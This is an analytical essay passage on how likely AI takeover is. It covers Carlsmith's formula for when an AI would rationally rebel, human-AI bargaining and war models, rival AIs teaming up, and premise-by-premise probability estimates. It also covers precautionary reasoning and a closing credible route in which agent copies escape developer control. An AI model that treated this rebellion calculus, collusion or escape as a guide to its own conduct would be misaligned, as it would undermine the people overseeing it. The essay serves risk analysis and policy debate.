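An agent that finds a way to take over may still decide against it. Grace notes that taking over the universe would help with most of her goals, including romance, if it took no effort or resources. She finds the idea laughable because it would be extremely hard and take vast resources. Takeover would presumably be easier for an AI, but she asks whether it would be easy enough to be obviously the best move.

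Carlsmith's essay breaks this question into parts. Write $p$ for the AI's chance of success, $A$ for how much it values success, $F$ for how it rates failure, $I$ for how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and $N$ for the value of its best option without rebelling. An attempt is then worthwhile if

$$pA + (1-p)F - I > N$$

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and behaving well at 60. If it has no scruples, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worth −50, because people would punish or erase it, the threshold rises to 73%. If it also dislikes deceit and violence enough to take 15 points off the value of rebelling, the threshold is 83%. An AI that expects people to replace it soon might value behaving well at only 10, and with no scruples or fear of punishment, it would rebel at any chance of success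 above 10%.

A lower-bound argument may count a route as feasible if it has a one-in-four chance of success, but most of the AIs in this example would turn that route down. Even sound evidence that takeover is feasible may therefore concern a route that no sensible agent would try.

When takeover is so easy that an AI has many routes that are almost sure to work, the AI has little reason to fear failure and can choose a route that doesn't violate its scruples. It then only has to like the result slightly better than its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes takeover would be this easy, and that without this assumption, the step from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try to take over" is much harder to defend.

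An AI with a middling chance of taking over might prefer to make a deal. In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Matthew Barnett says one reason to worry less about violent takeover is what the AI would lose by attempting it. Another commenter there doubts that an AI capable enough to help build its successors would settle for a fair reward.

Simon Goldstein (2025) examines the problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model in which war is a failure of bargaining. Suppose that humans and an AI are dividing 100 points of influence, that the AI would win a war 30% of the time, and that each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The AI can expect 20 points from war and humans can expect 60, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40. But if the AI puts its chance of winning at 60%, it will reject anything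 below 50, and humans who still put it at 30% won't offer more than 40.

Goldstein thinks such failures are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. He also expects commitment problems. If an AI will be far stronger next year, humans have little reason to trust its promise to be content with 30 points unless something can enforce it. Karnofsky wouldn't count on a compromise with AIs that could defeat us entirely. The model supports his view, because an AI that is certain to win and would lose nothing in a war has no reason to accept less than everything.

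Rival AIs make a takeover by any one of them less likely to succeed. Carlsmith expects that by the time the first superintelligence appears, somewhat weaker AIs will have improved computer security and may be helping to monitor that superintelligence. But if people depend on dangerous AIs to restrain one another, those AIs might team up, or each might stop taking orders for its own reasons.

Rivalry could also make a takeover deadlier. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in our bodies and the rest of the biosphere, and because we might build a rival superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that killing us would gain it very little, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth more resources, so even a weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough to save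 us. He sees many ways an AI might develop one.

Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano still considered billions of deaths reasonably likely after a takeover. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction was a conflict between powerful AIs, in which one side could lose the war by delaying a few days to spare people. So an author who has shown why an AI would want control needs a further argument for why it would want everyone dead.

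### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky tried to address the missing motive by changing the question. He argued that very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and that if we are about to create one, we should ask not why it would be dangerous but "Why wouldn't it be?"

In some fields, we expect the people who build something to show that it is safe. Yudkowsky's draft describes how engineers show that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons, with a margin for safety, and nobody expects drivers to prove that it will collapse. MIRI takes a similar attitude to software, arguing that complex new programs go wrong in dozens of ways that their programmers didn't foresee, so people should start out pessimistic about any program that lives depend on.

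Grace applies the standard argument about AI to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours, they can do far more than any one person, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to destroy us, but most people think of corporations as a manageable problem. Perhaps that is because they are made of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to do worse. Grace answers that the argument about AI then has to mention these differences and show that they matter.

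Two of the differences favour Karnofsky. We have centuries of experience with companies and none with systems that could overpower everyone. A government can also break up a company after it misbehaves, while a takeover allows no second try. The burden isn't impossible either, because a developer would only have to vouch for one system, just as a bridge engineer only has to vouch for one bridge.

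But the shift settles only who has to produce the evidence, not how likely takeover is. If developers can't explain why their system is safe, then nobody knows whether it is safe, which is alarming but isn't a reason to think that takeover is likely. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

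### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to identify the underlying disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models broke the guests' remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and another model merged the results. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise, as Yudkowsky did with his brackets.

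The researchers compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements, which are those that don't follow from another disagreement.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
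|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and seldom about whether extinction would be bad. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. This evidence comes from guests on one podcast, who aren't a fair sample of experts, and language models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted lines of reasoning, but their check didn't cover the classification.

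Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying dispute as design versus emergence: whether AI's makers can anticipate and control it, or whether its abilities and failures will go beyond what they can foresee. Twelve pessimists described a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it harm us, because people design it and it didn't evolve. A lower-bound argument that relies only on human-level copies directly challenges the ten who doubt that superintelligence is near. It gives those who doubt that AI would have harmful drives no reason to change their minds, because they can accept all its claims about what AI could do.

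## Turning the argument into a probability

Two people can accept the same lower-bound argument and still disagree enormously about how likely takeover is. To see why, write the probability of takeover by some date as a product:

$$P(T) = P(B) \times P(M \mid B) \times P(A \mid B, M) \times P(W \mid B, M, A)$$

$B$ means that somebody builds a system with the abilities in question, $M$ that its goals give it a motive for takeover, $A$ that it attempts it, and $W$ that it wins. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability of one event if all the earlier ones have happened.

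A lower-bound argument mainly raises the chance of winning. If that chance is 10% and the other three factors are 50%, 30% and 40%, the probability of takeover is 0.6%. An argument that raises the chance of winning to 60% raises the probability of takeover to 3.6%. Even if winning were certain, the probability would be only 6%, the product of the other three factors.

A lower-bound argument supports a chance of success only under the circumstances it assumes, so the overall chance also depends on how often those circumstances hold. Suppose that a route works at least one time in four when no government suspects anything, and that this is true of half of all attempts. The argument then supports an overall chance of at least 12.5%. This lower bound would be higher for an AI that could wait until no government was suspicious.

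The argument can also change the other factors. If many human-level copies would be enough to take over, people may build a sufficiently capable system sooner than if it took superintelligence. A better chance of winning also makes an attempt more attractive to an AI with a motive. But people who believe the argument may build less or guard their systems better.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each premise of the argument that Thorstad later criticised. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that help in gaining power,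 such as research, strategy and persuasion.

Other people have since assigned probabilities to the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the estimates of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave theirs when they reviewed Carlsmith's original report.

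| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
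| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **5%** | **0.2%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** |
| **The same, with permanent loss of power at 100%** | **13%** | **4%** | **46%** | **0.004%** |

The bottom row shows the most that a lower-bound argument could raise Carlsmith's total through the premise it bears on most directly, from about 5% to about 13%. A real argument would raise it less, because that premise also covers how people respond. Carlsmith gave the premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the complete disempowerment of humanity, and the world might respond effectively in between.

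The same argument would hardly change Kokotajlo's total, because he already thought that AIs would win. It would multiply Thorstad's total by 200, but only to about one in 23,000, because he thought alignment would almost certainly not be that hard. The superforecasters' total would rise twentyfold.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the earlier stages. His figures imply a 14% chance that misaligned AI does $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and theirs imply 10%. Given such damage, his chance of an existential catastrophe is 38% and theirs is 2%. Part of this gap is philosophical, because the superforecasters doubted that permanent disempowerment would be so bad. The rest is about whether AIs that had already done great damage could go on to take over, which lower-bound arguments are meant to answer.

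Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, which was reasonable because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident.

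In May 2022 he also raised his own estimate of the total probability from about 5% to more than 10%. He had never considered the original figure precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The premise about building such systems has since become much more likely, given how fast AI has improved. Raising its probability from 65% to 100% and leaving the other premises unchanged would bring the original total to about 8%.

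### Combining several routes

An author who describes three routes to takeover will want to know what they add up to. If route $i$ works with probability $p_i$, then

$$\max_i \, p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one route works}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

If three routes each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, since the chance that all three fail is $0.9^3$, or 73%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%.

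The higher figure, 27%, is the chance that at least one route works. An AI has that chance of succeeding if it can try again after a failure or find out in advance which route is open. If it has only one try and can't tell the routes apart, its chance is 10%, however many routes there are.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues for considering many routes to disaster at once, since any one of them could be enough. Sotala is answering critics of the story that most discussion had followed, in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The critics rightly pointed out that this story contains many specific details, any of which might be wrong.

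He varies the story in several ways. An AI need not be superintelligent if it has the few abilities that a takeover requires, such as hacking or manipulating people. It might not have to escape, because its owners could release it for profit, out of trust, or out of desperation. It could also be in charge while officially confined, if its advice to a company had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. There might be one AI or several, and if there were several, each might strike early in case another struck first.

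Taking one option from each list in Sotala's summary produces more than 300 scenarios, though some combinations don't make sense. The scenarios aren't independent, because most of them require someone to build an AI with harmful goals and everyone else to fail to correct it in time. If alignment turns out to be easy, most of them fail together. Sotala also includes catastrophes that kill ten million people but leave humans in control, and these don't count toward the probability of takeover.

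If several routes to takeover share a bottleneck, their combined probability can't exceed the chance of getting past it. The same is true of repeated attempts that all depend on the AI staying hidden. For example, if the AI has a 20% chance of getting past the bottleneck, and each of three routes then has an independent 50% chance of working, each route has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 17.5%, compared with 27% if the three 10% chances were independent.

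Alternative routes strengthen the argument most when they avoid the barrier a critic relies on. Sotala's examples of voluntary release count against the claim that developers would keep a dangerous AI locked up, because the AI wouldn't need to break out. Listing ten more ways to break out of the same well-guarded computer would add much less.

### Vivid stories and long chains

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but it often makes the story easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would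 then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations would be broken off in every case where both events happened.

Readers can easily make the same error with takeover stories. Suppose that takeover has a 5% chance, that a fifth of takeovers would involve a pandemic, and that in 30% of those the AI would bribe a laboratory technician to start it. The full story then has a 0.3% chance, although many readers will find it more convincing than the bare claim that AI will take over. A critic who refutes the story has ruled out only that 0.3%, which leaves a 4.7% chance of takeover by other means.

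Splitting an outcome into many steps can also make it look far too unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, for a combined chance of at most 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win.

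A low advance estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable, as *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes. Silver's mistake was more likely in his probabilities for the later stages. These should have assumed that Trump had already passed the earlier stages, since a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than expected.

The same thing can happen with takeover. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy or hard for an AI to take over. In an easy world, the AI passes each of six stages 95% of the time, and in a hard world only 5%. Its average chance at each stage is 50%, and raising that to the sixth power gives the same 1.6%. But the true probability is about 37%, nearly all of it from the easy world. An AI that has passed four stages is almost certainly in the easy world, so it has about a 90% chance of passing the last two.

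Another problem besides correlation is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities and tend to choose ones nearer the middle, as Yudkowsky points out. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance but a cautious forecaster gives each one 60%, the total falls from 53% to 5%. With ten steps it falls from 35% to 0.6%. A step may also be unnecessary because the outcome can happen another way.

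Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. The multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are, and some outcomes do need many things to go right. Carlsmith discusses these dangers and notes that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide steps it still needs. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

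A better check is to estimate the total probability directly and compare it with the product of the premise probabilities. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times their product, and Kokotajlo's was 65%, compared with a product of 44%. We would expect this pattern if people underestimate the probability of the steps in a long chain, though they may also just be bad at direct estimates. The product of the medians also needn't equal the median total, because the person with the median estimate for one premise may not have the median estimate for another.

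*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar problem with listing many routes. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 1%, that chance is just under 10%. Few people can intuitively tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance when the event has never happened, so an author with a long list of routes can greatly exaggerate the total without noticing.

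The estimate also depends on whether the author treats safety or catastrophe as the default, because the other outcome then has to be explained, and a long list of requirements makes it look improbable. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland complains that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe, when he could have asked what has to happen for us to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety needs six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, we reach it only 26% of the time.

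### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from survival. Their argument for doom has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, one of these must be false, and they describe four main ways in which that could happen:

- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
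- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each of these is a layer of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The results for several imaginary forecasters vary widely.

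| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only ninefold. Someone who gives every layer a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a probability of destruction between 32% and 81%. The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which is an arithmetic error.

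Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is far too confident, because every layer has a serious problem. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, and even human-level systems might be dangerous in large numbers. A ban would need the whole world to agree while each country and company had reasons to cheat. Powerful systems may compete with us for resources and resist our attempts to control them. Oversight has to keep working for a few thousand years, the period the paper considers. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 37%.

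They conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. To keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did. This is a useful challenge to anyone who rejects each argument for doom without saying how humanity survives.

But the numbers depend on how finely one divides the layers. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, two layers give a 25% chance of destruction, four give 6%, and eight give 0.4%. The moderate optimist's answer therefore comes partly from the decision to list four. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other ways to survive but leave readers to add them.

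Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's either, because his stop at 2070 and because they don't count every takeover as destruction. They include near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice, but not a world in which AIs hold political power and leave people free in their private lives. That world would count as a takeover if humans couldn't reverse it.

Their scheme also applies lower-bound arguments to a different factor, the chance of a technical plateau. They use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival. If large numbers of human-level copies could do that, a plateau would protect us only if AI progress stalled before human level, which is less likely. If the moderate optimist cuts the chance of such a plateau from 50% to 10%, the chance of destruction rises from 6% to 11%. To say how much a lower-bound argument adds to the total, an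 author therefore has to say which factors it changes.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI takeover is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

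Those judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a late-2022 forecasting contest, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2023 post, one participant disputed that they had argued much.

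We can usually judge forecasters by their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Yet even with the more sensitive of two common scoring methods, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

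This is a strong point against citing a good record of forecasting elections as support for a 1% risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that 1% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty counts against both sides, and asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

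Some forecasters think there are relevant cases to count. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects comparisons that include the effect of humans on other species, the record of dangerous inventions, and the share of resources that governments and companies control. These comparisons suggest that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is between one in 10,000 and one in six. They also suggest that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of human resources, so on this evidence takeover looks considerably more likely than extinction.

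The inventions show how much judgment goes into such figures. No invention has wiped us out yet, so the estimate depends on what one assumes at the start and how many inventions one counts as threatening. With the starting assumption Freitas-Groff uses, the estimate after $n$ harmless cases is

$$\frac{0.5}{n + 1}$$

The estimate is about 6% if you count 7 threatening inventions and 0.6% if you count 80. Freitas-Groff accepts that people will choose different comparisons but thinks we still learn which ones a high or low estimate depends on. The highest estimates rely mostly on what humans did to other animals.

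A single estimate can also hide a wide range of possible risks. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are so uncertain. Suppose that takeover needs three steps, and that each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, independently of the others. The average risk is 1.7%, but this combines a one-in-eight chance that the risk is 12.5% with a seven-in-eight chance that it is 0.25% or less. The average is still the right figure for a single bet, but it doesn't show which steps are easy, which would be more useful for deciding what to research.

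Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She defends assigning probabilities to unique and rare events, and thinks these probabilities can help policymakers. She also argues that numbers let us see who consistently predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about progress, and recommend forecasting AI milestones. But a good record on milestones is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, for the same reason that a good record on elections is.

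People who distrust the total probabilities can still learn from the factors behind them. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which questions would most change the minds of people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. The worried group's questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI would visibly seek power in harmful ways. A lower-bound argument about what AI could build or do therefore bears on one of the sceptics' main doubts, but the worried group would probably learn more from alignment research.

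Any estimate also depends on a guess about what people will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with an asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody acted, but we can't do that for AI, because people create the danger, and the companies that build AI also work on making it controllable. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom given each safety strategy may be more useful for choosing between strategies than a single overall figure. A forecast of ten per cent if developers keep racing and three per cent if they don't may be no more accurate than a single figure of six per cent, but a government can see from it how much the forecaster thinks a change of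 course would reduce the risk.

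## What a bare possibility can justify

Someone can accept that AI could take over, distrust every estimate of how likely that is, and still have to decide whether to fund safety tests or vote for a ban. Putting off the decision is also a choice, because AI companies keep developing AI in the meantime.

### The break-even probability

The standard rule compares the cost of acting with the expected loss from not acting. If a disaster has probability $p$ and would cost $L$, and a measure that costs $c$ would prevent it, the measure is worth taking when

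$$pL > c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

The ratio $c/L$ is the break-even probability. People who disagree about $p$ can still agree on what to do if all their estimates fall on the same side of it.

Suppose a safety testing programme meant to prevent human extinction costs $20 billion. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure US regulators use, the loss from extinction comes to $8,000 trillion. A programme that removed all of the risk would break even if the probability of extinction were one in 400,000. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would break even at one in 40,000.

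A worldwide halt to advanced AI development would cost far more. Suppose it meant giving up $40 trillion in growth and medical progress, about a third of the world's output for one year, and removed only half the risk of takeover because someone might cheat. The halt would break even if the risk without it were 1%.

Now suppose we know only that the probability lies between 0.38% and 3%. These were the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the superforecasters and the AI experts, respectively, in the 2022 tournament.

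| Measure | Net result if the risk is 0.38% | Net result if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Gain of $3 trillion | Gain of $24 trillion |
| Halt | Loss of $25 trillion | Gain of $80 trillion |

Testing is worth the money at both ends of the range. The rule doesn't settle whether to halt, because the break-even point for halting lies inside the range. One way to decide is to choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. Halting when the risk is low wastes $25 trillion, and failing to halt when it is high forgoes $80 trillion, so halting is the better choice by this criterion. But if the top of the range were 1.2%, failing to halt would forgo only $8 trillion, and not halting would be the better choice.

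A lower-bound argument on its own leaves the bottom of the probability range near zero, where even the testing programme loses money. Anyone who wants to justify spending with such an argument therefore needs some reason to think the probability is above break-even, though for cheap measures that reason can be quite weak. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic model, gives an idea of how much spending this could support. It finds that in most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

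### Rules for people who distrust the numbers

The strict precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it therefore forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Halting AI development might let a less careful country take the lead, and enforcing a halt might start a war, so the strict principle would forbid both building advanced AI and stopping others from building it.

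A milder form of the precautionary principle says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's threat to human existence could, in theory, require precautionary regulation under international law, because scientists still disagree about the threat. The milder form avoids paralysis, but which measures are cost-effective still depends on how probable the harm is. The same problem arises in the debate over AI consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that precaution on behalf of AI systems that might be sentient needs a probability threshold, and that nobody can say with confidence which side of it a given system is on.

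Ignoring a risk until someone can quantify it, as some would, amounts to treating an unknown probability as zero, and this has ended badly before. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. They could explain how the seals would fail but had too few trials to calculate the odds. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about one in 100.

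It often makes sense to pay for more information before deciding whether to halt. In the example above, suppose that 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be the true figure. Halting immediately would gain $28 trillion on average. A study that revealed the true figure would let governments halt only in the dangerous case, for an average gain of $40 trillion, so the study is worth up to $12 trillion. But governments could lose the chance to halt while they wait, perhaps because the technology has spread to too many computers. If the probability of that is above 31%, they do better to halt immediately.

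The study must also be able to support either conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in a passage quoted by Lawfare that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger" too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government improve its ability to detect AI risks and develop policies that it can scale up as the threat grows.

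Finally, planners can prefer measures that help in many scenarios. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes this approach as a response to "deep uncertainty", in which the parties to a decision can't agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how much each outcome matters. Planners look for an option that does tolerably well whichever model is right, rather than for the best option. Better computer security, for example, helps against criminals and hostile states as well as rogue AI. But a measure that helps in many scenarios can still fail in the worst one. Stockpiles of food and generators would help after most disasters but do almost nothing against an AI that already controlled the army.

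### Pascal's mugging

Expected-loss reasoning is hard to trust when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later developed. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you with an astronomical amount of happiness. If you think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, the stranger can promise a quadrillion times the value of your wallet, and by the expected-loss rule you should hand it over. The stranger can always promise enough to outweigh your doubt, unless the probability you assign to the promise falls as fast as its size grows.

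The halt in the earlier example shows how the same thing can happen with AI. Suppose extinction also prevents $10^{16}$ future lives, each valued at a million dollars. The halt then breaks even at a probability of about one in 125 million. At that level nobody can tell a sound estimate from one that is a thousand times too high. There may also be a one-in-125-million chance that the halt itself causes extinction, and the rule would then give an equally strong reason not to halt.

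We could decide to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which is about whether AI systems matter morally, says that a 2% chance would still call for a response but that we could debate whether to ignore a chance of one in a hundred million. A cutoff lets us refuse the mugger, but it is somewhat arbitrary, and a company could evade it by dividing one large risk into many small ones that each fall below it.

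Price answers that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer from anyone prepared to defend those estimates, but someone who says only that the risk is above zero can't use it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes only this weaker claim in part of its argument, where it says that a particular objection to AI risk lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero, so a risk still exists. That is correct, but so weak a conclusion doesn't favour any policy over another. The paper also cautions that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small".

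### How safety engineers handle it

Engineers seldom wait for everyone to agree on a failure's probability before guarding against it. Certification rules for large airliners require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers of many nuclear power plants must show that emergency cooling would protect the fuel if the largest coolant pipe suddenly broke in two, though no commercial reactor has ever had such a break. Once there is a credible way for the system to fail, the builder must show that the design blocks it, even if nobody has proved that the failure is likely.

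It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the builder, who knows the design best and can change it. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, adds that the burden should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. To avoid missing a heart attack, emergency rooms investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that setting aside the risk of extinction requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously.

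But taking a risk seriously means giving up much less than abandoning a technology does. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That rate is per flight. Aviation as a whole has a few serious accidents every year, which people accept because flying is useful. A limit for AI would also have to account for its benefits, and governments have not yet agreed on a limit, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

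The rule also needs a test of credibility, or anyone could hold up a project by inventing disasters. A route to takeover seems credible enough to put the burden on the builder if it meets four conditions:

- Someone has written out the steps, and none of them is a phrase like "gains control" that covers the hard part.
- Each step relies on something that people or AI systems have already done, or on a calculation that experts have checked, and the new system might plausibly close whatever gap remains.
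- The access and time it assumes are close to what the builder plans to give the system, or to what the system could get for itself.
- Informed critics have tried to block it, and the barriers they found don't clearly hold.

The mugger's story fails immediately. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology route fails the second condition for now, because nobody knows how to get from designed proteins to machines that build stiffer machines. RAND's greenhouse route is a credible way to kill everyone, but it is not yet credible that an AI could arrange it, so for now it justifies more action by chemical regulators than by AI developers.

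The strongest candidate is a route that starts with copies of an agent escaping their developer's control and continuing to work together on other computers. Agents have already organised themselves and broken into another company, Hugging Face. A developer of more capable agents should have to show that copies can't escape, or that someone would catch them quickly. Escape is only an early step in a takeover, but blocking it also blocks the later steps that depend on it.

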